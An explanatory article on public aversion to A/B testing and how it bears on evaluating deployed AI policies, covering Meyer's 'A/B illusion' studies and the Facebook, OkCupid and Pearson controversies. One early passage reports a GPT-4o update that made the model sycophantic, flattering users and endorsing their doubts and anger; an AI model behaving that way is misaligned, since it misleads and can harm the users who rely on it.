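# Public aversion to A/B testing and the evaluation of deployed AI policies

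## What an A/B test is and which AI policies are tested

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to policy A or policy B to compare the policies' effects. Internet companies run them constantly. Microsoft alone runs 100,000 a year, according to Kohavi et al., and the bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2018) reported in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study – and Fail to Study – Their Customers* that a user of the search engine Bing is in some fifteen experiments on any given day. Most tests compare small details such as the colour of a button, and nobody notices them, but a few caused a scandal. Some observers were puzzled that critics objected to a comparison of two policies when nobody had objected, or seemed likely to object, to a company giving one of those policies to everyone. Developers of AI systems can use the same method to compare models, prompts and safety rules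 on live users, so they could face the same reaction.

A chatbot might show a crisis-support message whenever a user writes something that suggests a risk of suicide. The current message, A, takes several paragraphs to express concern, explain what a helpline does and list services. A designer suspects that people in distress do not read that much, and proposes message B, which has two sentences and one phone number. The company could give A to everyone or B to everyone without testing one against the other, which is called universal implementation. Or it could run an A/B test, randomly assigning half of the users to A and half to B, and count how many people in each half open the link to the helpline. Each policy in the experiment is called an arm, as is the group of people who receive it.

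The wording of that message is an AI policy, which is any choice about how a deployed AI system behaves. The choice of model version is another. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, making it more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything, is also an AI policy, and it can change in the same release as the model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as writing that the April update first went out with a system prompt that had unintended effects. When two policies change together, comparing the old package with the new one cannot separate their effects.

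AI policies also include refusal rules, safety features and routing rules, which decide which model answers a question. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most queries about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology to a different model, Opus 4.8. The company expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

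### Why companies assign users by chance

Suppose the company with the crisis message skips the test and switches everyone from the longer message to the shorter one on July 1. In June, 60 of the 1,000 users who saw the longer message complained. In July, 48 of the 1,000 users who saw the shorter message complained, so the new message looks like an improvement.

The shorter message is in fact worse. In this invented example, students trigger the message by accident while writing essays about *Romeo and Juliet*, and 10% of them complain about the longer version, compared with 2% of other users. Half of the people who saw the message in June were students, but only a fifth were in July, when schools were closed. This change alone would have reduced complaints to 36 if the company had kept the longer message. There were 48 because the shorter message irritates both groups more, raising their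 complaint rates to 12% and 3%. The fall of 1.2 percentage points that the company saw is therefore the sum of a 2.4-point fall from the change in users and a 1.2-point rise from the shorter message.

| | Students | Other users | Complaints | Share who complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, longer message for everyone | 500 | 500 | 60 | 6.0% |
| July, shorter message for everyone | 200 | 800 | 48 | 4.8% |
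| July A/B test, longer message | 100 | 400 | 18 | 3.6% |
| July A/B test, shorter message | 100 | 400 | 24 | 4.8% |

The last two rows show the result of an A/B test on the July users. Random assignment puts about 100 students and 400 others in each arm, and the difference between the arms is the 1.2 points that the message causes. The company does not need to know that being a student affects complaints, or who is a student. Assignment does not depend on age, mood or anything else about a person, so whatever affects complaints is spread roughly equally between the arms. Both arms also cover the same weeks, with the same holidays and news. Chance still leaves some imbalance, and with 500 people in each arm, a gap of six complaints could easily be luck, so a real test would need many more users.

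The same problem arises in any before-and-after comparison. In the newspaper article *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, Meyer and Chabris imagined a chief executive who writes to her employees about how much their peers save for retirement. If savings then rise, the letter may have worked, or the economy may have improved. If savings fall, they might have fallen further without the letter. Letting people choose a version themselves does not solve the problem. Users who chose the shorter crisis message in a settings menu would probably differ from those who kept the longer one, and those differences may produce the result, as Meyer notes of self-sorted groups in general.

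In one real case, the dating site OkCupid removed all photographs for seven hours on January 15, 2013, to celebrate the launch of a blind-date app, and then compared that day with a normal Tuesday. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), a post by one of the site's founders, reports that overall activity fell sharply. Yet people replied to messages more and had better conversations, as Rudder put it in a radio interview, *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014). However, the users who stayed on the site without photographs were not typical of a normal Tuesday, and they may simply have been more talkative. One of Rudder's observations does suggest that the photographs themselves had an effect. When the photographs came back, 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations that had begun without them, and those conversations "melted away".

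In practice, software assigns people to arms. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes the system that Facebook used. The software joins the experiment's name to the user's ID number and puts the result through a hash function, a fixed calculation whose output looks random. The output determines the user's arm, so a person sees the same version on every visit. Because the calculation includes the experiment's name, a person's arm in one test is unrelated to their arm in the next. The arms can differ in size (one of the paper's examples gives 80% of visitors one button text and 20% another). The software could also assign each story in a user's feed separately, instead of assigning the whole user to one arm. The crisis message should be assigned by person, since someone in distress might otherwise get the longer message on Monday and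 the shorter one on Tuesday, and nobody could tell which of them led to a call.

### Other ways to release or check a policy

Companies have several other ways to bring in a policy or try it out, and people sometimes call all of them "testing".

In a staged rollout, the company releases a change to a small share of users first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. If it starts with employees, one country or volunteers, a comparison of early users with the rest has the same defect as the July complaints. If it picks the early users at random and records the same outcomes for everyone else, the rollout is also an A/B test while it lasts. Bakshy and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a translation feature goes to a random 20% of users in the United States and a random 5% elsewhere. Americans are overrepresented among users with the feature, so a fair comparison has to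 match Americans who have it with Americans who don't.

A holdout is a group that a company keeps on the old policy so that it can measure the effect of the new one. During the 2012 presidential election, Facebook showed 97% of its voting-age users in the United States a banner at the top of the screen encouraging them to vote. The other 3%, chosen at random, got no banner. Statistically, this is an A/B test with groups of very unequal size. It may look different to the people involved, since nearly everyone gets the new policy and a few don't. If the chatbot company had already moved nearly everyone to the shorter crisis message, the holdout would be the small random group that still sees the longer one.

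A shadow test runs a new system on real users' requests without randomizing anyone. Only the engineers see the new system's output, and users see the old system's. The chatbot company could use a shadow test to learn how often a new detector of suicidal language would trigger the crisis message, and how often it would do so by mistake. The company could not learn whether the new detector would lead more people to call the helpline, because users would not see the messages it triggered.

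Access by application does not randomize anyone either. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. MacRumors reported that it went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and that Anthropic planned to widen access through a larger program for trusted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company still limited the successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and life sciences. The company decides who gets the model with fewer safeguards, for reasons related to the applicant. If Mythos users misused their model less than Fable users did, the difference would reflect the vetting at least as much as the safeguards.

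Early access for chosen customers works in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), a small group of firms tried Claude Opus 4.6 on their own work for some days before its launch. Testers at one of them, bolt.new, kept their first impressions to themselves to avoid biasing each other. This was a sensible precaution, but the trial was still not randomized because the customers were selected.

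### Facebook, OkCupid and Pearson

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the Facebook experiment, which tested whether people write more gloomily when they see fewer cheerful posts from their friends. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its ranked stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. One experiment left out some posts that contained positive words, and another left out some that contained negative words. Depending on the user, each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out of the feed on a given viewing, though it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. Compared with the controls, people who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word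 in a thousand. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by 0.07 points. The researchers had counted users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules for research on people, but wrote that the data collection may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and of letting participants opt out.

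Fortune (2014) quoted the privacy activist Lauren Weinstein, who wondered on Twitter whether Facebook had killed anyone, given its scale and the number of depressed people who use it. Kramer apologised in a Facebook post for the distress the study had caused. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, a scholarly account of the affair, links the strength of the reaction to the study's size and its reputation in the press as a "mood-altering experiment".

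OkCupid joined the argument deliberately. In the July 2014 post that also described the day without photographs, Rudder announced that the site had misreported its match percentage, a score for how compatible two users are. It showed 90% to some pairs whose real score was 30%, and told some good matches that they were bad ones. The site then measured how often a first message led to an exchange of four, which it counted as a real conversation. Both the true score and the displayed one affected how often this happened, and Rudder concluded that the "mere myth of compatibility" worked as well as the truth. Afterwards the company told the users their correct scores. The post does not give the number of people involved, but in an interview for WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match*, Rudder spoke of "five-hundred or so people who sent messages".

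One commenter on the post accepted the site's other experiments as A/B tests but called this one "just lying to people". PJ Vogt, one of the WNYC interviewers, compared it to a restaurant giving its customers food poisoning to find out whether its food is good. Alex Goldman, the other interviewer, said he would have emailed 500 users first to ask if they would take part in an unspecified experiment. According to MediaPost, two law professors, Grimmelmann and Henry, wrote to Maryland's attorney general that Facebook and OkCupid had both broken a state law on informed consent. Rudder replied to the interviewers that only an experiment could have shown whether the algorithm was worse than random, in which case the site would have been misleading everyone.

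The OkCupid case is still not a good example of the puzzle, though the point about the algorithm is fair, because one arm of the test showed users false scores. Showing them to all users would surely have caused an outcry as well. The Facebook study is harder to classify. Facebook's ranking software already left out most of what friends wrote, and few people complained about that, but nobody asked users whether they would accept a feed with fewer cheerful posts.

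The education publisher Pearson's test avoids this problem because both of its new policies were well-meant and fairly mundane. Herold (2018) reported in *Pearson Tests Growth-Mindset Messages in Software* that the company had randomly assigned 165 American colleges, with more than 9,000 students, to different versions of its software for programming courses. In one version, students read that skill comes with effort ("No one is born a great programmer"). In another, they saw a high figure for the number of attempts a problem might take, which was meant to make failure less discouraging. A third had no special messages. Pearson did not ask the colleges or the students for consent. Ben Williamson, who studies data in education at the University of Stirling, called it concerning that "low-level psychological experimentation" was going on without students necessarily knowing. Pearson's share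 price fell noticeably. The company answered that this was a minor product update and that federal guidelines do not require consent for research on normal educational practice.

The students without messages attempted 212 problems, compared with 174 for those who read about effort and skill and 156 for those who read about the number of attempts. The encouragement seems to have put students off. However, the students who read that skill comes with effort finished more of the problems they started, and were more likely to solve one that they had first got wrong. Pearson had also randomly assigned whole colleges, so differences in how instructors used the software could account for part of the gap in attempts, as Pearson's Kristen DiCerbo acknowledged. Still, nobody at Pearson had expected the messages to reduce the number of attempts. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) noted in *Objecting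 to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that no one had complained about the older software, which offered no encouragement. They thought it unlikely that any users would have complained if Pearson had simply added the messages for everyone.

### The "A/B illusion"

Three years before the Pearson test became public, Meyer (2015) named this pattern the "A/B illusion" in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, with Facebook and OkCupid as the main cases. The illusion is the mistake of finding it more suspicious to randomize users between two conditions than to roll out one of them, untested, to everybody. In their newspaper article of the same year, Meyer and Chabris wrote that people notice the risk, the uncertainty and the imbalance of power when a company compares A with B, but overlook all three when the company just imposes A. Meyer later told Nautilus,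 in *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, that the launch of Facebook itself changed how people express their feelings, with unknown effects on their well-being, yet nobody called for a federal investigation of it.

By "illusion", Meyer meant that this way of judging experiments is mistaken. *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (Meyer, 2015), a reply to critics, limited that claim to low-risk tests that measure what a practice does to the people subject to it. In 2015 it was still a guess that ordinary people judge experiments this way. The evidence came from public controversies, and Meyer and colleagues later conceded how selective it was: people angry enough to post about a test leave a record, while acceptance of a policy applied to everyone can only be inferred from silence. They went on to test the guess with samples of the public.

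## Experiment aversion: the first measurements and the reasons people gave

Meyer and colleagues tested the guess in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Most were Americans taking short surveys on Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs) or Pollfish (which surveys people on their phones). The rest were healthcare providers. Each participant read a vignette, a short invented story about somebody in charge who has a problem to solve. In one version this person adopts policy A for everyone, in another policy B for everyone, and in a third runs an experiment that randomly assigns people to A or B. The participant rated the decision on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (very appropriate), then briefly explained the rating.

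Each participant saw only one version, which psychologists call a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design, each person judges every option. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, defended the between-subjects design as realistic, because people who hear about a new policy rarely learn what the decision-maker could have done instead.

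The researchers chose pairs of policies that people found acceptable, and about equally so, often after testing them with other participants. If either policy had been unpopular, low ratings for the experiment would have been unsurprising. From the second study on, they registered their methods and predictions in advance.

The researchers were looking for the A/B effect, which is rating an experiment as less appropriate than the average of the two policies it compares. Experiment aversion, in the strict sense, is rating the experiment as less appropriate than even the policy one likes less. Someone who gives policy A a 5, policy B a 2 and the experiment a 3 shows the A/B effect, because 3 is below the average of 3.5. They don't show experiment aversion, because 3 is above 2, and they may just dislike B.

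The 2019 studies could measure only the A/B effect, and only by comparing groups. No participant judged both policies, so the studies could not show that people who thought both A and B were fine also thought it was unethical to test them against each other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made that claim about the studies in Bloomberg Opinion's *Human guinea pigs help humanity*, and it may be true of many people.

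### The hospital checklist

The 413 participants in the first study read about a hospital director who wants to reduce infections from a procedure in which doctors insert a plastic tube into a large vein. The procedure can save a patient's life, but the infections can be deadly. In version A, the director gives every doctor who performs the procedure a new ID badge with the standard safety precautions printed on the back. In version B, he hangs a poster with the precautions in every procedure room. In the third version, he thinks of both ideas and runs an experiment, randomly assigning half of the patients to doctors with the badge and the other half to rooms with the poster. Some readers of this version also learned that after a year the director would have all patients treated in whichever way had the higher survival rate.

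The average rating was 3.93 for the badge and 4.35 for the poster. It was 2.74 for the experiment, slightly below neutral, even though each patient in it would get one of the two policies other participants had approved of.

Readers rated the badge 1.19 points higher than the experiment on average. Whether that gap is large depends on how much ratings vary within each group, so researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation. The result is an effect size called d. Here the standard deviation was about 1.27 points, so d was 0.94. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 0.94 would mean that a random reader of the badge story gave a higher rating than a random reader of the experiment about three times out of four, compared with half the time if there were no effect. For the poster, d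 was 1.32.

The researchers repeated the study with the same text, with a longer text, and with phone users from Pollfish. Participants rated the experiment lowest every time, though by a smaller margin than in the first study. In slides presented in October 2019, Meyer and colleagues reported an overall effect size (d) of 1.08 in the first study, 0.89 in the exact repeat and 0.57 among the phone users. The effect was therefore real in this scenario, but its size depended a good deal on who was answering.

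### Self-driving cars, pensions and basic income

Hospitals might be a special case because patients expect a doctor to do what is best for them, so 2,270 more people judged decisions in seven other areas. In the table, d compares the experiment with the two policies taken together.

| Area | Objected to policy A | Objected to policy B | Objected to the experiment | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 0.53 |
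| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 0.44 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 0.42 |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 0.42 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 0.41 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 0.39 |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 0.09 |

The policies are fairly ordinary. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, describe the choice for teachers as one between vacation days and bonuses. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, adapted several of the other scenarios for a German study. In their version of the retirement scenario, an employer who wants new staff to join the company pension plan either offers 15 investment funds instead of 10, or points out the most popular of the existing 10. In their genetic scenario, a company that sells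 ancestry tests also offers its customers health results, either for all conditions or only for those that doctors can prevent or treat.

The self-driving scenario is the closest to AI. A chief executive wants drivers to be as free as possible but also safe. In Chlond and colleagues' wording, he can fit every car with a lever that switches between self-driving and human driving, or program every car so that any use of the brakes, accelerator or steering wheel puts the driver in control. In the experiment, half of the cars the company sells have the lever and half have the automatic override, and after a year the company uses whichever design proved safer in all its cars. The rule for how a driver takes over from the software is an AI policy, just like a chatbot's refusal rule.

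Among people who read about only one of the two designs, 11.5% and 19.0% objected, compared with 28.0% of those who read about the experiment. The designs' average ratings on the five-point scale were 4.20 and 3.98, and the experiment's was 3.51. The experiment was less popular than either design, but 72% of its readers did not object, and its average rating was still above neutral. This was true in all seven areas, which makes the hospital study, where the average was below neutral, look unusual. When Heck and colleagues later had the same people rate both designs and the experiment, they found the A/B effect for the cars but no experiment aversion in the strict sense.

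It is unclear how far this result carries over to chatbots. A car can kill someone, and its buyer keeps the same controls for years, so a test of two system prompts might bother people less. But a driver can see whether the car has a lever, while a chatbot's users usually can't tell which prompt they were given.

The study found no clear effect for basic income, although 21.9% of people objected to the experiment, about as many as objected to the one on genetic testing. The two basic-income policies were less popular than the genetic-testing ones, with averages of 3.73 and 3.75 compared with 4.13 and 4.30, which left a smaller gap between the policies and the experiment. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the retirement policies were only slightly more popular than the basic-income ones, and the retirement experiment still averaged only 3.27. The basic-income result may be partly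 due to chance. About 100 people read each version, and with groups of that size a measured d of 0.09 is compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.3. The study is therefore weak evidence that basic income is an exception.

### A favourite arm, unequal treatment and chance

Meyer and colleagues looked for the causes by changing the story to remove a possible cause, to see whether the effect remained, and by reading people's written comments. For four of the experiments, two coders independently sorted the comments into categories and agreed well. People wrote the comments after giving their ratings, so some may be justifications they thought of afterwards, and a person who did not mention a concern may still have had it.

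People may object to the experiment because they prefer one of the two options. Someone who reads only about the badge probably doesn't think about posters, but someone who reads about the experiment hears about both and might decide that a poster is more useful than small print on the back of a badge. Giving half of the patients the badge then looks like giving them worse care. Such an objection is sometimes reasonable. For example, women with breast cancer may care a great deal whether they have a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, or a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour, even if both treat the cancer equally well.

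In the first hospital study and its exact repeat, 14% of the people who read about the experiment wrote that one policy was better or that the experiment treated patients unequally. When the researchers left these people out, the effect size d was still 1.14 in the first study and 0.78 in the repeat. Others may have preferred one policy without saying so, however.

The next scenario therefore gave readers no reason to prefer either treatment. Several drugs are approved for high blood pressure, and Doctor Jones prescribes "drug A" to all his patients, prescribes "drug B" to all of them, or assigns his patients to the two drugs at random. Readers knew nothing else about the drugs. Only 4% of those who read about the experiment complained of inequality, but the effect (d = 0.96) was about as large as in the hospital scenario, so it does not require a preference for one arm. However, Dietvorst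 and colleagues, who criticised both the statistics and the scenarios, pointed out that only the experimental version describes a doctor who is unsure how to treat his patients.

Readers who could not tell which drug was better might still have thought that one of them must be. On that view, the experiment would give the worse drug to half of the patients, chosen at random. If Doctor Jones gives everyone drug A, they may all get the worse drug, but at least he treats them alike.

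To test this, the researchers moved Doctor Jones to a walk-in clinic where some doctors prescribe drug A, others prescribe drug B, and patients see whichever doctor is available. Even if Doctor Jones prescribes drug A to all his patients, someone who arrives ten minutes later may see a colleague and get drug B. Real clinics and emergency rooms work like this too. In Geisinger's press release *New research shows disapproval of randomized controlled trials may impede ability* (2019), Meyer explained that doctors' habits depend on who trained them and which journal articles they happen to have read, so such patients are already "basically being 'randomly assigned'". The experiment adds a record of who got which drug, so the doctors can find out which one works better.

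The effect shrank by about a third, to a d of 0.64. It should have disappeared if people objected only to unequal treatment or to chance, because every version of the story now contained both. Some of the objection may still be to inequality or chance, but the two drug studies had only about 300 participants each, so part of the drop could be luck. Chance itself seems to have been a minor concern, since no more than 6% of the people who read about any of the coded experiments complained about randomization in their comments. Readers may also have minded that the doctor in the experiment deliberately let chance choose the drug, which does not happen when a patient gets drug B because of a queue.

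On Pollfish, however, the walk-in scenario produced a d of only 0.15, with a p-value of 0.055. If there were no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eighteen. The study had more than 700 participants, over twice as many as the one that found 0.64. The order of the answers on the screen had a very large effect on the ratings, so these participants may not have been reading carefully. Meyer and colleagues counted the result as consistent with the others. It points in the same direction, but it would convince few people on its own.

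### Missing consent and suspect motives

None of the vignettes mentioned consent, and the director did not ask patients before hanging up the posters or before running the experiment. Yet across the four coded experiments, 18% of the people who read about the test complained that patients had not consented or had not even been told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy.

Meyer and colleagues had predicted this difference and thought it inconsistent. A patient in the badge half of the experiment is in the same position as a patient in a hospital that uses badges for everyone, since neither has agreed to anything and nobody knows whether the badge works. Many readers probably noticed the lack of consent when they saw the word "experiment" because they knew that medical research usually requires it. American hospitals often treat a project like the checklist as quality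 improvement, which falls outside the federal rules for research, but few readers would know that. This explanation doesn't settle whether experiments need consent more than policies do.

Missing consent could explain some of the effect, but the studies don't show how much. None of the 16 tested this directly with a version in which the director asks the patients first. If consent was what people wanted, the effect should have been smaller in that version.

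People may also distrust the experimenter. A reader might see a director who experiments on patients as a mad scientist satisfying his own curiosity. The researchers partially tested this explanation by telling some readers that the director would give all patients the better method after a year. This should have reassured anyone who suspected a trivial or sinister purpose, but it made almost no difference to the ratings across six experiments with 1,302 participants.

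The test was fairly weak, because even the shorter version describes a director who wants to reduce deadly infections. His aim was already clear, and the extra sentence explained only what he would do with the results. The test also can't rule out that people would be more suspicious of a company that stands to make money from an experiment. In both hospital studies with coded comments, the longer version drew more complaints about experimenting on people (34% against 22% in the first study and 32% against 21% in the repeat). Perhaps the mention of survival rates reminded readers that some patients might die during the experiment.

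### The proxy illusion of knowledge

People often think they understand how something works, such as a zip, until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this an illusion of knowledge. Meyer and colleagues found a version that concerns other people's knowledge, the proxy illusion of knowledge, in which people believe that experts already know which policy works, or at least ought to know. To people who believe this, a doctor who prescribes drug A to everyone seems to have a good reason, while a doctor who compares A with B seems incompetent.

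This belief could produce the A/B effect both by raising the ratings of the policies and by lowering those of the experiment. In the coded comments, 120 people, or 9.5%, expressed some version of it. Of these, 56% used it to explain why an untested policy was appropriate, and another 18% to explain why a test was not. Judging by the comments, then, its main effect was to make people trust the policies. It was more common in one of the drug scenarios, where, according to the slides, about a fifth of those who approved of a policy and about a fifth of those who objected to the test mentioned it.

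The belief that doctors know which drug is best is often wrong for blood-pressure drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration does not necessarily require evidence of how a drug compares with others, or of how well it works in everyday use, before approving it, so individual doctors have to choose by experience or habit. In the walk-in scenario, readers could see that the doctors disagreed. Each doctor gave one drug to everybody, so readers could not reasonably suppose that the doctors were picking the best drug for each patient. Yet readers of the policy versions expressed the proxy illusion of knowledge more often there than in the other three coded experiments.

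The wording of the vignettes may have led some people to approve of the policies because they thought somebody had already tested them. Meyer and colleagues presented the policies as management decisions and mentioned no evidence, because organizations usually announce policies that way. In one vignette, Doctor Jones decides on drug A, and nothing suggests that he is guessing. People might have given lower ratings if the vignette had said he was. The finding would still be just as relevant to companies, which also tend to announce a change as an improvement without mentioning their doubts.

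Chlond and colleagues found something similar when they asked their German participants how much they thought was already known about each policy area. The more people thought was known, the less likely they were to favour a test. This is only a correlation, and people who dislike a test for some other reason may tell themselves that it is unnecessary. Still, the result fits the idea that people object to a test partly because they think there is little left to find out.

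### The word "experiment"

The most common complaint was about experimentation itself. Of the people who read about a test, 24% wrote that the director or doctor was "playing with lives", treating patients like "guinea pigs" or otherwise experimenting on them when he should not. Only one of the 791 people who read about a policy in those studies made this complaint, although a director who hangs up posters everywhere is also trying something out on patients.

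Sunstein suspected that many more participants felt a quick "ick" at the idea of an experiment but did not put it into words. This is plausible but hard to test with comments, since those participants would not have mentioned the feeling.

The vignettes used the word "experiment" only for the tests, and Meyer and colleagues thought the word might partly explain the aversion. Fischer, Grewenig and colleagues (2024), in *The E-word*, checked this in a representative survey of more than 1,900 people in Germany. They asked whether the government should evaluate policies on a small scale before introducing them widely, and used the word "experiment" in only some versions of the question. Three quarters of the respondents were in favour, and the word made no difference overall.

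This makes it less likely that the word "experiment" alone puts people off. But the word could still affect how people react to the vignettes, because the survey asked about evaluating policies in general. It may sound more alarming in a story about a doctor and his patients than in a question about public administration. A better test would be to give people the story of Doctor Jones with and without the word.

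Meyer and colleagues concluded that missing consent, a dislike of controlled experiments and the proxy illusion of knowledge all seemed to contribute, but that none of them explained most of the effect. They suggested that people may be following a rule of thumb that experiments are risky and uncertain. This rule would often be useful, since many experiments are, but it would mislead people in cases like the checklist, where the policies are just as uncertain as the experiment. They also thought that people may be unfamiliar with the method, since the first true randomized experiment took place less than two hundred years ago and the statistics behind such experiments date from the 1920s.

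### Education and expertise

The effect does not seem to come from misunderstanding, because people who knew more about science did not show less of it. Education, a degree in science or engineering, and scores on a scientific literacy test explained almost none of the differences in how people rated the experiments. Heck and colleagues found no consistent link between ratings and demographic characteristics either.

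Chlond and colleagues' quiz on scientific reasoning included a question about comparison groups. Two scientists want to know whether a new plant food works. One would give it to 1,000 plants and see how many grow more than before, and the other would give it to 500 plants and compare them with 500 that get the usual food. Participants with higher quiz scores were no more likely to support a test of a policy. People can apparently understand why a comparison group is useful for plants and still not want one for patients. Alternatively, since the other questions asked things like whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, the quiz may be a poor measure of whether people apply this understanding to new cases.

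Experts in the field did not differ much either. Meyer and colleagues emailed either the checklist or the walk-in clinic scenario to healthcare providers at Geisinger, the American health system where several of the researchers worked. These providers would know how a hospital tries to prevent infections and how arbitrary a doctor's choice between two similar drugs can be. For the checklist, d was 0.86, within the range found among the general public, and for the clinic it was 0.87, somewhat higher than the 0.64 on Mechanical Turk.

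The result is more striking because Geisinger's staff supported research in principle. In an earlier survey of 126 people there, most of them clinicians, 98% agreed that evidence supports the need for a "learning health system", which builds research into everyday care so that care can keep improving. All 41 Geisinger leaders interviewed also supported the general idea. Nobody matched these people with those who rated the experiments, and they may not have been the same people. But with support that high, many of those who objected to the checklist experiment probably agreed that hospitals should learn from what they do, and perhaps did not see the experiment as an example of that.

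The providers' reaction suggests that a company's own staff may not be more relaxed about tests than its users. The providers were judging decisions that people like them make, and some of them could have run such an experiment or been subjects in one. If managers share the reaction, or expect it from others, they may adopt a policy without testing it or test it secretly, and Meyer and colleagues worried about both outcomes.

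### Ratings and behaviour

Participants in these studies read a few sentences about invented people and rated the decisions described. None of them was a patient in the hospital or a buyer of the car. A rating of 2 means that a participant found a decision somewhat inappropriate, but it does not measure whether they would complain, switch to another company or soon forget about it.

The vignettes could overstate or understate the objections that real tests provoke. They made people think about a test they would probably never have noticed in real life, so they may exaggerate how much trouble a typical test would cause. But they also described the experiments neutrally or even favourably, while news reports of real tests are often much more hostile. Meyer and colleagues thought their results might underestimate real objections for this reason. This seems right only for the few tests that become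 scandals, not the thousands that go unnoticed.

People's moral judgements can also differ from their choices. Chlond and colleagues studied a German charity programme that offers low-income households a voucher towards a more efficient refrigerator. Too few households were asking for the voucher. The charity could send a new letter stressing how much money a household would lose by keeping its old refrigerator, put a reminder tag inside the refrigerator, or run an experiment that assigned households to the letter or the tag at random. When asked which option was morally most appropriate for an imaginary manager, 39% of participants picked the experiment.

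In a second study, another 500 people voted on what to do with 200 actual households, knowing that the charity would carry out one randomly drawn vote. This time 72% chose the experiment, even though they could have left the programme as it was. Among 75 welfare officials and staff of the organization that runs the programme, 67% chose it.

Part of the difference comes from whether participants were asked what is most moral or what to do. When the story was still imaginary but participants said what they would do in the manager's place, 61% chose the experiment. People seem to have had some moral reservations but decided that the information was worth it. Those who voted also had a small personal reason to want good data, because some of them would later earn money by predicting how the households had responded, but it made little difference whether their chance of taking part in this task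 was 10% or 90%.

The refrigerator result may not extend to more serious policies, because a reminder in a refrigerator is nearly harmless. In the same German study, only 24% of participants picked the experiment as the morally best option in the hospital scenario, and 8% did so in the genetic testing scenario. Nobody has offered people a real vote on experiments like those. The voters were also deciding for strangers, and neither the ratings nor the votes measured how a user would react to finding out that a company has been testing two versions of a crisis message on her.

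## Objecting to the experiment or to its worse arm

People who objected to testing the badge against the poster may have disliked something in the test, such as one of the two policies, rather than testing itself. The behavioural researchers Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn argued that this is usually why people object to experiments. *Critical Condition*, their 2019 paper in *Marketing Science*, reports six studies in which participants judged either changes in a company's policy or experiments testing those changes. When people found all of the policies acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When they found a policy unacceptable, they objected to the experiment too, but less than to the policy. The "critical condition" is the least acceptable policy in an experiment, which the researchers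 thought determines how people judge the whole experiment.

In Esade's interview *Why do people hate corporate experiments*, Simonsohn gave the example of an employer that wants its staff to go to the gym more. People don't mind if it pays employees €5 for going, so they accept a test that pays some employees and not others. They seem to hate a test of a fee for not going, but Simonsohn said "They really just hate the penalty". He thought the same of Facebook's emotion study, and that users would have objected even more if the company had shown everyone sadder posts.

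There are two possible explanations for why a test of a bad policy is more acceptable than the policy itself. Simonsohn's was that a test can teach us something. If he gave his students harmless electric shocks for no reason, people would think him cruel, but they might be more understanding if the shocks were part of a controlled experiment. A simpler explanation is that the test charges the fee to only some of the staff. Mislavsky (2018) found in his doctoral dissertation, *Measuring Preferences For Uncertainty*, that people judge a corporate experiment much as they would a simple gamble, near the "expected value" of its policies. If they rated the fee 2 and no fee 4, they would rate a test that split the staff equally between the two about 3. One could separate the two explanations by asking people about an employer who charges a random half of the staff and records nothing.

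The three researchers have stated their conclusion with varying strength. An earlier draft, listed on Wharton's *Robert Mislavsky* page, had the subtitle *People Only Object to Corporate Experiments if They Object to a Condition*. The published subtitle makes the weaker claim that people don't dislike an experiment more than its worst condition. That could be true on average even if some people object to tests of two policies they like, as long as others like testing enough to offset them. In the interview, Simonsohn returned to the stronger claim and called experiment aversion "a myth".

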